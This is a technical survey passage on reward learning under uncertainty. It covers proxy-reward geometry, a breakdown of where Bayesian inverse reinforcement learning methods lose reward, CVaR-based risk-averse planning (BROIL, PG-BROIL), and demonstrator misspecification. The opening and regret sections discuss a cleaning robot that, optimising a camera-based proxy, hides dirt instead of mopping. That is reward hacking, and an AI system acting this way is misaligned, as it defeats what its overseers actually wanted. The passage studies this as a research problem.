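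For the cleaning robot, the shape is a triangle with one action at each corner and the random policy in the middle. The proxy's direction is 65 degrees away from the true reward's. Because this angle is below 90 degrees, a step in the proxy's direction also raises the true return, at least at first. If the robot follows that direction from the middle, it reaches the edge where it never does nothing. There it mops 47% of the time, so its true reward is 0.47. It can then increase the proxy further only by moving along the edge, mopping less and hiding the dirt more. By the end of the edge, the proxy has risen by another 0.05 and the true reward has fallen to zero.

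Karwowski and colleagues drew the same picture for an MDP with two states and two actions, where the occupancies fill a two-dimensional region. With one of their proxies, the path turned at the boundary and ended at a different corner, and the true return fell after the turn. They measure angles after removing any part of a reward that affects all policies equally, so potential shaping doesn't change the angles.

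The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop optimising. An optimiser that always takes the steepest route gains less and less proxy return for the same amount of change in the occupancies. If the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, the true return can't fall while this gain stays above sin θ times its greatest possible value. For the robot, the threshold is 0.91 of the greatest value and the gain along the edge is 0.09, so the rule stops the optimiser at the edge. This avoids the fall, but the robot earns a true return of 0.47, when mopping every time would have earned 1.

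### Answering the charge that the example is contrived

Random sampling is a good way to check whether ordinary environments ever behave like the cleaning robot example, which was built only to make the claim fail. Karwowski and colleagues generated grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, grids with a cliff, branching trees, and MDPs with random transition probabilities and up to 512 states. In each environment, they drew two unrelated reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended in increasing amounts of the other to make ten proxies. They optimised each proxy at 27 levels of pressure and evaluated the resulting policies under the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return peaked and then fell.

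The 19.3% counts any drop, however small, and the value iteration used a threshold of 0.001. If that threshold applied to the largest change between sweeps, the values at γ = 0.99 could still be off by 0.1, so some of the smallest drops may be numerical errors. The rate also depends on how the researchers made the proxies. Blending in a random reward spreads the error over the whole environment, whereas a reward learned from demonstrations tends to be wrong where the demonstrator never went. The experiment shows that the failure is more than a curiosity, but the 19.3% doesn't predict how often it happens with learned rewards.

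Further experiments varied one factor at a time. The size of the drop correlated most clearly with the distance between the proxy and the true reward (0.29) and only weakly with γ (0.07). It did not correlate significantly with the number of states, which Karwowski and colleagues take as a sign that the problem will also matter in more realistic settings. These results are reasonable evidence about exact optimisation in random MDPs, the only kind of environment tested.

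They also tested the stopping rule on the original environments, and it prevented every drop, as the theorem guaranteed. The tests also showed how much true reward is lost by stopping early, which the theorem had not. The average loss was 10% in the random MDPs and 44% in the cliff grids. The rule also needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The experimenters could calculate this angle because they had written both rewards, but a user with a learned reward would have to estimate it.

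### Splitting regret into parts

A reward learner can lose reward because the demonstrations contain too little information, it makes incorrect inferences from them, or its planner fails to find the best policy for the inferred reward. In a tabular environment, a researcher can separate these losses by replacing one part of the method at a time with an exact version (or, for the posterior, a reference version) and scoring the resulting policy.

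This takes four policies. Exact planning with the true reward gives π\*. Exact planning with the mean of the reference posterior gives π_ref, and exact planning with the mean of the method's own posterior gives π_app. The method's own planner gives the final policy, π̂. The regret is then

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{\rho(\pi^*) - \rho(\pi_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{limited data}} + \underbrace{\rho(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \rho(\pi_{\text{app}})}_{\text{approximate inference}} + \underbrace{\rho(\pi_{\text{app}}) - \rho(\hat\pi)}_{\text{imperfect planning}}$$

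where every return ρ uses the true reward. This is a telescoping sum: the returns of the two middle policies each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel.

The inference term can be negative, but the data term can't, because no policy beats π\* under the true reward. In the earlier example with two routes, the exact posterior favours the long route, while a crude learner that keeps only the most probable reward takes the short one. If the true penalty for the red cell is only 1, the short route happens to be better, and the crude learner's inference term is −2. If the penalty is 10, the term is 7. The term's average over the posterior is 2.34.

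Averaging over many environments therefore helps. If the true rewards come from the learner's prior and the demonstrator behaves as the learner assumes, the average inference term can't be negative, apart from sampling noise. That guarantee doesn't cover the planning term. With the camera's reward, an exact planner makes the cleaning robot hide the dirt every time and earn nothing, while the sloppy planner with β = 2 earns 0.42, so the planning term is −0.42. A researcher who improved only the planner would see the robot do worse, and might wrongly conclude that the old planner was better at planning.

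### How QVIRL approximates the posterior

The QVIRL experiments are a good place to apply the sum because they compare two approximate methods with a reference posterior on the same grids. Both methods use variational inference, which adjusts the parameters of a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, to match the posterior as closely as possible. This is much faster than a random walk, but the result can be wrong if the family, or a shortcut in the fitting, doesn't suit the problem.

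QVIRL starts from the optimal Q-values, as ValueWalk does, and fits the distribution in four steps:

1. For each state and action, a neural network gives the mean and standard deviation of the optimal Q-value, along with a short vector from which the program calculates how strongly any two Q-values are correlated. When rewards depend only on the state, a table of state values and their covariances can replace this.
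2. The program converts these into a distribution over rewards by subtracting γ times the value of the best next action. The maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, so it combines the actions two at a time and replaces each maximum with a Gaussian of matching mean and variance.
3. It calculates the probability of each demonstrated action with a formula that moves the choice probabilities closer together when the differences between Q-values are uncertain.
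4. It adjusts the parameters to make the demonstrations probable while keeping the reward distribution close to the prior.

The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state doesn't change the demonstrator's choices. The data can therefore establish the differences between Q-values while constraining their overall level only weakly.

A researcher can also test a single step of this procedure. Bajgar and colleagues considered a shortcut for step 2 that needs less computation because it treats the action with the highest mean as certain to be the best. In a 3 by 3 grid, they took posterior samples and converted them to rewards with and without the shortcut. The results agreed in seven of the nine cells. In the other two, the best next action was uncertain, so the shortcut undervalued the next state and overestimated the reward. For example, if two actions have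 independent Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the better one has an average value of 0.56, but the shortcut uses 0. With γ = 0.9, the inferred reward is then 0.51 too high.

### Why AVRIL is too confident

AVRIL, the older method, comes from Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It keeps a Gaussian distribution *q* for each reward but only a single estimate of the Q-function. It trains both together by maximising

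$$\sum_{(s,a,s',a')} \Big[ \log P(a \mid s, Q) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,p(R)\big) + \lambda \log q\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')\big) \Big]$$

The first part makes the demonstrated actions probable. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises reward distributions that are far from the prior *p*. The third links the two estimates, with a weight λ that the user chooses.

The overconfidence comes from the third part. A single Q-function implies a single reward for each state and action, and the objective improves when *q* has a high density at that value. A Gaussian achieves this by centring on the value and narrowing, and only the penalty from the prior opposes this. The true posterior is wider because many Q-functions could explain the same demonstrations, each with its own rewards.

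The effect of λ is easiest to see for a reward whose implied value equals the prior mean. Holding the Q-function fixed and maximising the last two parts gives

$$\text{variance of } q = (1-\lambda) \times \text{prior variance}$$

for λ below 1. At λ = 0 the distribution is just the prior, at 0.5 it has half the prior's variance, and as λ approaches 1 it collapses to a point. The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the formula, although it should be one of the main influences on how uncertain the learner is.

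In practice, the collapse can be more sudden. Bajgar and colleagues ran AVRIL on a 3 by 3 grid with λ = 0.2. In five of the nine cells, the standard deviation of the reward fell below 0.2, when it should have been between 40 and 64. Raising λ to 0.5 reduced nearly every standard deviation below 0.001, and lowering it to 0.1 essentially returned the prior. They point out that the AVRIL paper doesn't explain how to choose a good value of λ.

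This also makes AVRIL a poor basis for deciding what data to collect. In another test, the learner used its uncertainty to choose where the expert should start each new demonstration. QVIRL nearly matched the reference method across 30 of these demonstrations, while AVRIL stopped improving after about 10.

### Applying the sum to 100 grids

AVRIL's original version is given only the demonstrations, not the transition probabilities, so its errors could come from missing information. In their earlier work on ValueWalk, Bajgar and colleagues tested this explanation by running AVRIL on a small grid with and without the transition probabilities. Without them, AVRIL failed to recognise an obstacle with a reward of −30, because the expert never stepped on it. Adding them fixed this error, but the posterior was still far too narrow, so the missing information explained only the first error.

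In the 100-grid comparison, Bajgar and colleagues gave AVRIL the full transition probabilities. They also chose the λ that brought its posterior closest to the reference posterior on ten other grids, which a user without a reference couldn't do. All three learners had the correct β of 2 and the prior that the experimenters drew the rewards from. The policies in the table come from planning for the posterior mean in a fully known grid, so the planning term should be close to zero.

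| | Reference posterior (ValueWalk) | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score (random = 0, optimal = 100) | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |
| Loss from limited data | 24.6 | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| Loss from approximate inference | 0 | 4.6 | 97.6 |
| 90% intervals that contain the true reward | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Distance from the reference's action predictions (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

About five sixths of QVIRL's regret comes from the data. A better inference method would recover at most a few points on average, so collecting more demonstrations is the more promising way to improve it. Its inference loss of 4.6 may be partly noise, because the standard errors of the two scores are about 2. Comparing the scores grid by grid would be more precise. Four fifths of AVRIL's regret comes from inference, so a better inference method is more promising there than more demonstrations.

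The last row of the table shows that weaker tests can mislead. AVRIL's predictions of the demonstrator's actions were almost as close to the reference as QVIRL's, but the two policies' scores differ by 93 points. A Q-function can predict the demonstrated choices well and still imply the wrong rewards.

Coverage alone can't show whether a learner used the demonstrations, because a learner that ignored them and returned the prior would also have 90% intervals that contain the true reward 90% of the time. The log-density that a posterior assigns to the true reward is more informative, because it falls when the distribution is too wide as well as when it is wrong. The average was −2.43 for the reference and −2.44 for QVIRL. The prior alone would score about −2.52 if its standard deviation is 3, as these figures suggest, so five short demonstrations reveal little about a typical cell. AVRIL averaged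 −7.57, far worse than the prior alone.

Some of the loss in the data term may also come from the learners' prior rather than from missing data. When Bajgar and colleagues generated the grids, they made the 10% of cells with the highest rewards terminal, meaning that the episode ends there. They also made other cells terminal at random, so about half of all terminal cells had unusually high rewards. The learners knew which cells were terminal, but their prior was the same for every cell and didn't reflect that terminal cells were more likely to have high rewards. A learner with a better prior might lose less than 24.6 points with the same demonstrations. The comparison doesn't include a policy planned from the prior alone, which would have shown how much the demonstrations contributed.

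The split also depends on which parts stay fixed. Bajgar and colleagues also planned a more cautious policy from each posterior, which maximises the average return over the worst 10% of rewards (the conditional value at risk, or CVaR). This barely changed the reference method's score and lowered QVIRL's by about four points, but it raised AVRIL's from −22.2 to 36.7. With cautious policies throughout, AVRIL's inference loss is 39.1 instead of 97.6. Both calculations use the same posterior, so a researcher who reports an inference loss should also say how the policy uses the posterior.

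### Why good returns had hidden the fault

Before these comparisons, Chan and van der Schaar had tested AVRIL on three standard simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a jointed arm and landing a spacecraft. With up to 15 demonstration trajectories, it reached the demonstrator's level on all three. But AVRIL acts on its Q-function in such tests, so the width of its reward posterior has no direct effect on the return.

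"Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" checked AVRIL's posterior on a grid, where AVRIL was least certain about the reward in cells that the expert rarely visited. This is the right pattern, but the paper compared it with a map of the expert's visits, not with a reference posterior. A posterior whose standard deviation is far too small everywhere can produce the same pattern.

On the same control tasks, Bajgar and colleagues found signs of problems with AVRIL that its return didn't reveal. With 15 trajectories, both AVRIL and ValueWalk came close to the expert's return. But with little data on the landing task, AVRIL's average log-probability for the expert's actions in unseen recordings was about −10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.00005 for a choice among four actions. Its predictions also tended to become less certain with more demonstrations, when they should have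 become more certain. These results suggested overfitting, but without a reference posterior they couldn't show how much of the problem lay in the reward distribution.

Chan and van der Schaar faced a similar difficulty with hospital data. They used AVRIL to predict when doctors would put intensive care patients on a ventilator, then trained a new policy on the reward that AVRIL had learned. The new policy predicted the doctors' decisions slightly less well than AVRIL's own policy. They attribute this to the weakness of reinforcement learning from fixed records, that is, to the planning term. They may be right, but there is no exact planner for patients with which to check whether the learned reward was also at fault.

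### When the best policy looks bad

Under the reference posterior, the policy that is optimal for the true reward has an average return of −4.1 over the worst 10% of rewards, compared with 59.9 for the policy planned from the posterior mean and −17.1 for a random policy. A correct posterior can produce this result, so the low return does not by itself show that the posterior is wrong.

In the two-route example, the short route is the right choice if the red cell's true penalty is 1, but after one demonstration of the long route, the evidence is against the short route.

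The same happens in the grids, where the optimal policy crosses cells that no demonstration reached. The planner computed that policy from the true rewards, which no learner had. If a learner matched the optimal policy in every grid after five short demonstrations, the researcher should suspect that the true reward had leaked into the training data.

The expected return under the reference posterior is a fairer score for inference than the return under the true reward, because luck in a particular grid doesn't affect it. On this measure, QVIRL's policy scores 106.4, 5.7 points below the policy planned from the reference mean. That gap is close to QVIRL's inference loss of 4.6 under the true reward. AVRIL's policy scores 5.4, the same as a random policy.

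## Risk-averse policies, from an exact linear program to policy gradients

A robot that plans for the average reward ignores how much the candidate rewards differ. In the two-route example, it takes the short route before any demonstration, despite a 10% chance that the red cell carries a penalty of 10. That may be a sensible gamble for a robot vacuum cleaner, but the maker of a self-driving car might give up some average return to avoid the bad case.

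In 2020, Brown and colleagues published Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), a method that makes this trade-off exactly in a tabular environment. A year later, two of them joined a larger group that kept the objective but replaced the exact planner with neural network training. Comparing the two versions shows what is lost without the exact planner.

### Measuring the bad cases

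A policy has a different expected return under each candidate reward, so a distribution over rewards gives a distribution over returns. Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the highest return that the policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least α. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst 1 − α of the distribution. For the two routes, with α = 0.9:

| Route | Return if the cell costs 1 | Return if the cell costs 10 | Mean | VaR | CVaR |
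|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −1 | −10 | −1.9 | −1 | −10 |
| Long | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

VaR does not reflect the danger of the short route. The route returns −1 with a probability of exactly 90%, and VaR does not depend on how bad the other 10% of outcomes are. At α = 0.91, VaR would drop to −10. Brown and colleagues also prefer CVaR because it is much easier to optimise. Finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

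With a finite list of rewards, the boundary of the worst 10% can fall in the middle of one reward's probability. A formula from finance handles this:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_{\sigma}\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma - X)_+\big]\right)$$

Here *X* is the return, σ is a trial threshold, and (σ − *X*)₊ is the shortfall below the threshold, or zero if there is none. For the short route and σ = −1, the shortfall is 9 with probability 0.1, so the formula gives −1 − 0.9/0.1 = −10. Any threshold from −10 to −1 gives the same result, and a threshold of 0 gives −19, so the maximum is −10.

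### The linear program

BROIL maximises a weighted sum of the mean and the CVaR:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\rho(\pi, R)] + (1-\lambda)\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha[\rho(\pi, R)]$$

At λ = 1 only the mean counts, and at λ = 0 only the CVaR. Three steps turn this into a linear program:

1. Describe the policy by its occupancies *u*. Its return under the sampled reward *r*ᵢ is then *r*ᵢᵀ*u*, which is linear in the unknowns.
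2. Add an unknown *z*ᵢ for the shortfall under each reward, and require it to be at least zero and at least σ − *r*ᵢᵀ*u*. The objective subtracts the shortfalls, so the solver makes each one as small as these limits allow.
3. Search for σ and *u* together. CVaR is already a maximum over σ, so no inner problem remains.

If *p*ᵢ is the probability of the reward *r*ᵢ, the result is

$$\max_{u,\,\sigma,\,z}\; \lambda \sum_i p_i\, r_i^{\top}u + (1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i\Big)$$

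$$\text{subject to}\quad z_i \ge \sigma - r_i^{\top}u,\quad z_i \ge 0,\quad u \ge 0$$

and the same flow constraints on *u* as in ordinary planning. (The appendix of the BROIL paper prints a plus sign before the shortfalls in one version. With that sign the solver could raise the objective without limit.)

For an 8 by 8 grid with four moves and 2,000 sampled rewards, the linear program has 2,257 unknowns. Brown and colleagues solved a 60 by 60 grid in about two minutes on a laptop. The solution is the best possible policy for the sampled rewards, so the only remaining error comes from the sample. But the program needs the transition probabilities and a table of occupancies, which rules out most large environments.

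### The weight at which the robot changes route

Let *p* be the probability that the robot takes the short route. Its expected return is −3 + 2*p* if the cell costs 1 and −3 − 7*p* if it costs 10. The mean is −3 + 1.1*p*. At α = 0.9 the worst tenth is exactly the case where the cell costs 10, so the CVaR is −3 − 7*p*, and the objective is

$$\lambda(-3 + 1.1p) + (1-\lambda)(-3 - 7p) = -3 + p\,(8.1\lambda - 7)$$

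The bracket changes sign at λ = 7/8.1 = 0.864. The robot always takes the short route when λ is above that value and always takes the long route when λ is below it. A user who sets λ to 0.5, hoping for a compromise, gets the same policy as at λ = 0. The switching point depends on the size of the possible loss relative to the average gain, so the same λ can produce a risky policy in one environment and a cautious policy in another.

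The robot's route also depends on α. At α = 0.5 the short route has a CVaR of −2.8, which is better than the long route's −3, so the robot takes the short route at every λ. After one demonstration of the long route, both the mean and the CVaR at α = 0.9 favour that route, so λ no longer affects the choice at that α.

### Comparing with the demonstrator

The robust objective has a weakness under potential shaping, which leaves the best policy for each reward unchanged but can change which rewards count as the worst.

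Suppose a shaping term adds 20 to the return of both routes in the case where the red cell's penalty is 10. No demonstration could reveal this change. The returns in that case become 10 for the short route and 17 for the long one, so the worst tenth now consists of cases where the penalty is 1. The CVaR becomes −1 for the short route and −3 for the long one, and even the most cautious robot takes the short route.

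The second version of BROIL avoids this by subtracting the demonstrator's return from the policy's return under each reward. Brown and colleagues call the difference baseline regret, although a higher number is better. If the demonstrator took the long route, the short route scores 2 when the cell's penalty is 1 and −7 when it is 10, with or without shaping. Its CVaR is −7, so the cautious robot takes the long route again. Subtracting the baseline doesn't affect the policy at λ = 1, because it shifts every policy's mean return by the same amount.

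This problem also affects training against an adversary that searches for bad rewards. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in small grid tasks, a persistent and significant share of the adversary's changes to the reward was along shaping directions. Removing those directions improved the policies' worst-case returns.

### Two small experiments

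Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a factory machine that ages through four states. In each state the agent can replace parts, at a high and somewhat uncertain cost, or do nothing, which is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive in the later states. They drew 2,000 rewards from a prior, without any demonstrations, and set α to 0.99.

The policy for the mean reward never repairs the machine. At λ = 0, the policy sometimes repairs it in the second and third states and always in the fourth. Between these two policies, average return fell slightly while CVaR improved greatly. The tail contains only 20 of the 2,000 samples, so another set of samples could give a noticeably different CVaR. In an environment this small, a researcher could score the policy on fresh samples with very little computation.

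The policy mixes repairing and waiting because each action does badly under different reward functions, and a mixture limits the loss from either. But BROIL averages over the policy's random choices before it calculates the CVaR, so mixing limits the average loss over many trips, not the loss on a single trip. In the two-route example, a robot that chose by tossing a coin would have an expected cost of 6.5 if the red cell cost 10, although every actual trip would cost either 3 or 10.

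The second test used a grid of red and white cells with unknown costs. One demonstration kept to the white cells and never visited the top right corner, so the learner couldn't tell whether to cut through the red cells from there. With 2,000 posterior samples and α = 0.95, the methods behaved as follows:

| Method | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| BROIL, mean only (λ = 1) | Takes the shortcut through red cells |
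| BROIL, robust version (λ = 0) | Takes a shortcut through one red cell |
| BROIL, baseline regret (λ = 0) | Avoids red entirely |
| Maximum entropy IRL, which ignores risk | Moves very randomly, sometimes away from the exit |
| LPAL, which plans for the worst possible reward | Avoids red, but often takes a long time to leave |

The robust version enters a red cell because some of the sampled rewards also penalize white cells, which gives a long detour a large total penalty. The baseline version doesn't count this penalty against the detour, since the demonstrator would have been penalized for white cells too.

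BROIL beat the other two methods on both mean return and CVaR, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Brown and colleagues say they built the grid to show the method's benefits. They also scored every policy on the posterior rather than on a chosen true reward, and BROIL maximises exactly that score. No method could have had a higher CVaR than BROIL at λ = 0 on the same samples, so only the size of the gap is informative.

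They could have avoided sampling here. The reward has two weights, and they fixed the length of the weight vector at 1, so the only unknown is an angle. Solving the grid for each of 360 angles would give a posterior by enumeration, and would take less work than the roughly 10,500 planning problems they solved to draw 2,000 samples.

### From the program to gradient steps

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended the method to continuous states and actions and unknown transition probabilities. Their version, PG-BROIL, represents the policy as a neural network. It uses a policy gradient, which changes the network's parameters so that actions with better than expected results become more likely. Each round has five steps:

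1. Run the current policy and record a set of trajectories.
2. Add up the rewards along each trajectory under every sampled reward function *r*ᵢ, and average them to estimate the policy's return *v*ᵢ.
3. Find σ by a line search. The CVaR formula is made of straight pieces that meet at the values *v*ᵢ, so it is enough to try each of those values and keep the best, σ\*.
4. Give every action in the trajectories the weight below.
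5. Change the network so that actions with positive weights become more likely and actions with negative weights less likely.

$$w = \sum_i p_i\, A_i \left(\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}[\sigma^* \ge v_i]\right)$$

The advantage *A*ᵢ measures how much better the action is than the policy's average under *r*ᵢ. The last factor is 1 for rewards in the tail and 0 for the others. At λ = 0 the update therefore depends only on the rewards under which the policy currently does worst. CVaR has kinks where no gradient exists, so this is a subgradient, which replaces the gradient at those points.

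The method needs no more experience than an ordinary policy gradient, because it can score the same trajectories under any number of rewards. But the returns are estimates, and the method is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. The linear program had that guarantee because its objective was concave in the occupancies, which made every local optimum a global one, but the objective generally isn't concave in the parameters of a neural network.

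The two-route example also reveals an error in the weights. Set α to 0.85, so that the tail contains all of the 10% where the cell costs 10 and a further 5% where it costs 1. The true CVaR is −3 − 4*p*, and the robot should reduce *p*. The line search correctly sets σ\* to the return for the cheap cell. But the condition σ\* ≥ *v*ᵢ then counts the cheap cell with its full probability of 90%, instead of the 5% that belongs in the tail:

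$$\frac{0.1 \times (-7) + 0.9 \times 2}{0.15} = +7.3 \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{0.1 \times (-7) + 0.05 \times 2}{0.15} = -4$$

With λ = 0, the setting meant to be most cautious, the published formula would push the robot towards the short route. Counting only the part of the boundary reward that lies in the tail fixes this. The error can matter when the list of rewards is short, but it is negligible with thousands of equally likely samples, because the boundary sample is then a tiny part of the tail.

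### A cautious policy that is worse on both measures

Javed and colleagues first tested PG-BROIL with a known prior over rewards. In one task, a point-shaped robot moves towards a goal past a gray region of uncertain value. The effect of entering the region has this distribution:

| Effect on the reward | −500 | −40 | 0 | +40 | +50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 5% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

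The average is +5, so a robot that ignores risk should cut through. (The paper's reward formula has the opposite sign, but its text and results fit the table here.) At the paper's setting of α = 0.96, the tail is the worst 4% of outcomes. The worst reward has a 5% probability, so it fills the whole tail, and the CVaR is the return when the effect is −500.

As λ fell, the robot stayed farther from the gray region. But the policy trained with λ = 0.2 dominated the one trained with λ = 0, meaning it was at least as good on both mean return and CVaR and better on one of them. In the exact program, the λ = 0 policy has the highest possible CVaR, so another policy could at most match it on that measure. Javed and colleagues attribute the result to unstable training caused by too much focus on the tail.

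They suspect that the abrupt switch between 0 and 1 in the weights is responsible. They also tried the entropic risk measure, a smooth alternative to CVaR, and report similar results, so the switch may not be the whole explanation. Noisy estimates of the worst return could also be responsible. A grid version of the task would help separate these causes. The linear program would give the best achievable CVaR, and the researchers could replace the estimated returns with exact ones while keeping the same network.

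### Learning from a few preferences

In three other tasks, PG-BROIL used posteriors from Bayesian REX, a method that infers rewards from preferences between demonstrations. In TrashBot, a simulated robot should collect trash and stay out of a gray border. In Reacher, an arm should reach a target, sometimes with an uncertain region in the way. The third task is the Atari game Boxing. The last column of the table shows policies trained on the posterior mean, which is the λ = 1 objective.

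| Task | Preferences | Training runs | λ | Measure | PG-BROIL | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot | 3 | 10 | 0.8 | Trash collected | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| | | | | Steps in the gray border | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Reacher | 5 | 3 | 0.15 | Steps at the target | 102.0 | 94.5 |
| | | | | Steps in the uncertain region | 1.7 | 13.5 |
| Boxing | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | Game score | 23.9 | 1.7 or less |

The TrashBot result has a plausible explanation. The preferred demonstrations spent more time in the white area, so the mean reward gave about equal weight to collecting trash and to being there. Some of the sampled rewards gave the white area a negative weight, and a policy that also has to do well under those must collect trash. None of the other methods, including behavioural cloning, collected more than 3.4 pieces. The result for the gray border is less secure, because in an appendix test with the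 same amount of training, PG-BROIL averaged 2.0 steps in the border, more than the 1.2 for the posterior mean.

In Reacher, the difference in steps at the target is small compared with the standard deviations of 60 to 70. PG-BROIL entered the uncertain region less often, but no demonstration went there, so the posterior gave the region weights anywhere from −1 to +1. Counting steps in the region as failures assumes the region is harmful. If it were harmless, avoiding it would only lengthen the path.

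All three tasks use two or three hand-written features, such as whether the robot is in the gray border or whether the boxer has just been hit. In Boxing, the true score is the number of hits landed minus the number taken, and the features include both kinds of hit, so the learner only had to find the right weights. The networks made planning approximate, but the description of the reward was about as simple as in a small grid.

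Javed and colleagues also reduced the TrashBot posterior to only 20 samples, so at α = 0.95 the tail is a single reward. In the two-route example, there is a 12% chance that all 20 samples from the prior would give the red cell a low penalty. The robot would then take the short route at every λ, because CVaR can't protect against a reward that is missing from the sample.

### Choosing λ by the true score

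For TrashBot and Boxing, the paper reports results for the best λ. Identifying it required comparing true scores, which a user who doesn't know the true reward couldn't do.

The two-route example shows how much choosing λ by true return can lower the reported regret. Suppose a researcher tries λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9 before any demonstration and reports whichever has the higher true return. The researcher reports λ = 0.9 and the short route if the red cell's penalty is 1, and λ = 0.5 and the long route if it is 10. The reported regret is zero either way, although the robot has no information about the penalty. With λ fixed in advance, the expected regret is at least 0.70.

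This selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap in TrashBot, where PG-BROIL collected more than twice as much trash as any other method. But λ was 0.8, 0.15 and 0.3 in the three tasks, and the best value for TrashBot with the entropic risk measure was 0.7, so a user has little guidance for a new task. Javed and colleagues also found that λ had little or no effect unless α was above 0.8. It would be fairer to choose λ and α on one group of tasks and report the scores on another, or to report the scores for every setting, as the paper's appendix does for TrashBot.

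Caution doesn't guarantee a higher true return either: in the 100-grid comparison by Bajgar and colleagues, it slightly lowered QVIRL's score.

### Other rules for an uncertain reward

CVaR is harder to estimate than VaR when extreme rewards are common, because it depends on how extreme they are. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, tested this with two actions whose rewards had the same heavy-tailed distribution, except that one was slightly better throughout. With 1,000 samples per action, a learner using VaR picked the better action considerably more often than one using CVaR. Their method uses VaR and allows for errors in the reward distribution. It outperformed BROIL on mean return and VaR, although only their method optimises VaR.

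Two other approaches drop the weighted sum altogether. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) minimises the worst loss over all rewards that fit the data, which requires no probabilities. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes actions in proportion to the probability that each is best. For the two routes, before any demonstration, the rules give:

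| Rule | Chance of the short route | Return if the cell costs 1 | Return if it costs 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 100% | −1 | −10 | −1.90 |
| Mixing by probability | 90% | −1.20 | −9.30 | −2.01 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 22% | −2.56 | −4.56 | −2.76 |
| Highest CVaR, α = 0.9 | 0% | −3 | −3 | −3.00 |

The exact calculation shows what is lost under each rule, but which rule is right depends on how much the user minds the bad case. One advantage of mixing is that the agent keeps trying different behaviours. In the 2026 paper's experiment, which trained a small language model on mathematics problems with an ensemble of unreliable judges as the reward, mixing was more robust to the judges' errors than pessimistic methods.

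Some recent work still depends on exact planning. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) assumes an exact planner in its analysis and implements it by listing policies in a finite test problem. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses a grid much like the two-route example, where a car can take a shortcut past a hazard that appears only a few times in the data. An agent that applied CVaR to a set of plausible estimates of the hazard stayed safe throughout, while one that applied it to a single best estimate did not.

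The same distinction matters for language models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that apply CVaR to a model's responses, averaging over the worst-scoring ones under a single reward model. This guards against occasional bad responses, but not against a harmful response that the reward model scores highly, because that response won't be among the worst-scoring ones. Applying CVaR across possible reward models requires a distribution over them, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that a standard reward model doesn't provide this because it outputs only one number per response. An ensemble of reward models can supply an approximate distribution, but any mistake that all its members share will remain in the worst case among them.

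## When the simulated demonstrator matches the learner's assumptions

Nearly all the tests so far used the same formula to produce the demonstrations and to interpret them. In the 100-grid comparison, for instance, a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 2 supplied the data, and every learner assumed that same model and β. Exact computation only ensures that the learner draws the right conclusion from its assumptions, so its answer can still be wrong if those assumptions are false.

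### The inverse crime

Scientists who reconstruct an object from indirect measurements, such as the shape of a body from the waves it scatters, call this an "inverse crime". *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) credits the term to Colton and Kress, who used it for tests that use the same model to simulate the measurements and reconstruct the object. They warned that success in such a test is trivial.

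Reward learning has the same structure, in that a planner turns a reward into behaviour and the learner infers the reward from that behaviour. In a typical test, the learner is given the demonstrator's choice rule and β, the reward features, the transition probabilities, the discount factor, and the prior from which the experimenter drew the reward. This practice is still common. For example, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) pairs Boltzmann demonstrators in a grid world with a learner that uses maximum entropy IRL, which assumes nearly the same choice rule.

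The learner usually also sees everything the demonstrator saw. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that medical records can lack something the doctor knew, so a good decision looks like a mistake and the learned reward can be misleading. In the two-route example, if a driver took the long route because of a fallen tree that the learner can't see, the learner would infer a high penalty for the red cell.

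### The wrong β in the two-route example

One demonstration of the long route raised the probability that the red cell costs 10 from 0.10 to 0.48, and the robot switched to the long route. That calculation used β = 1. Suppose the person does have β = 1, but the robot assumes β = 0.1, which describes someone who chooses almost at random:

$$P(\text{long} \mid \text{cost } 1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.2}} = 0.45, \qquad P(\text{long} \mid \text{cost } 10) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.7}} = 0.67$$

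$$P(\text{cost } 10 \mid \text{long}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.67}{0.1 \times 0.67 + 0.9 \times 0.45} = 0.14$$

This probability is below 2/9, the point at which the two routes are equally good, so the robot takes the short route. It correctly calculates an expected regret of 0.99 under its own assumptions, but for people with β = 1, the expected regret is 3.38. The robot would take the long route only if it assumed a β of at least 0.31.

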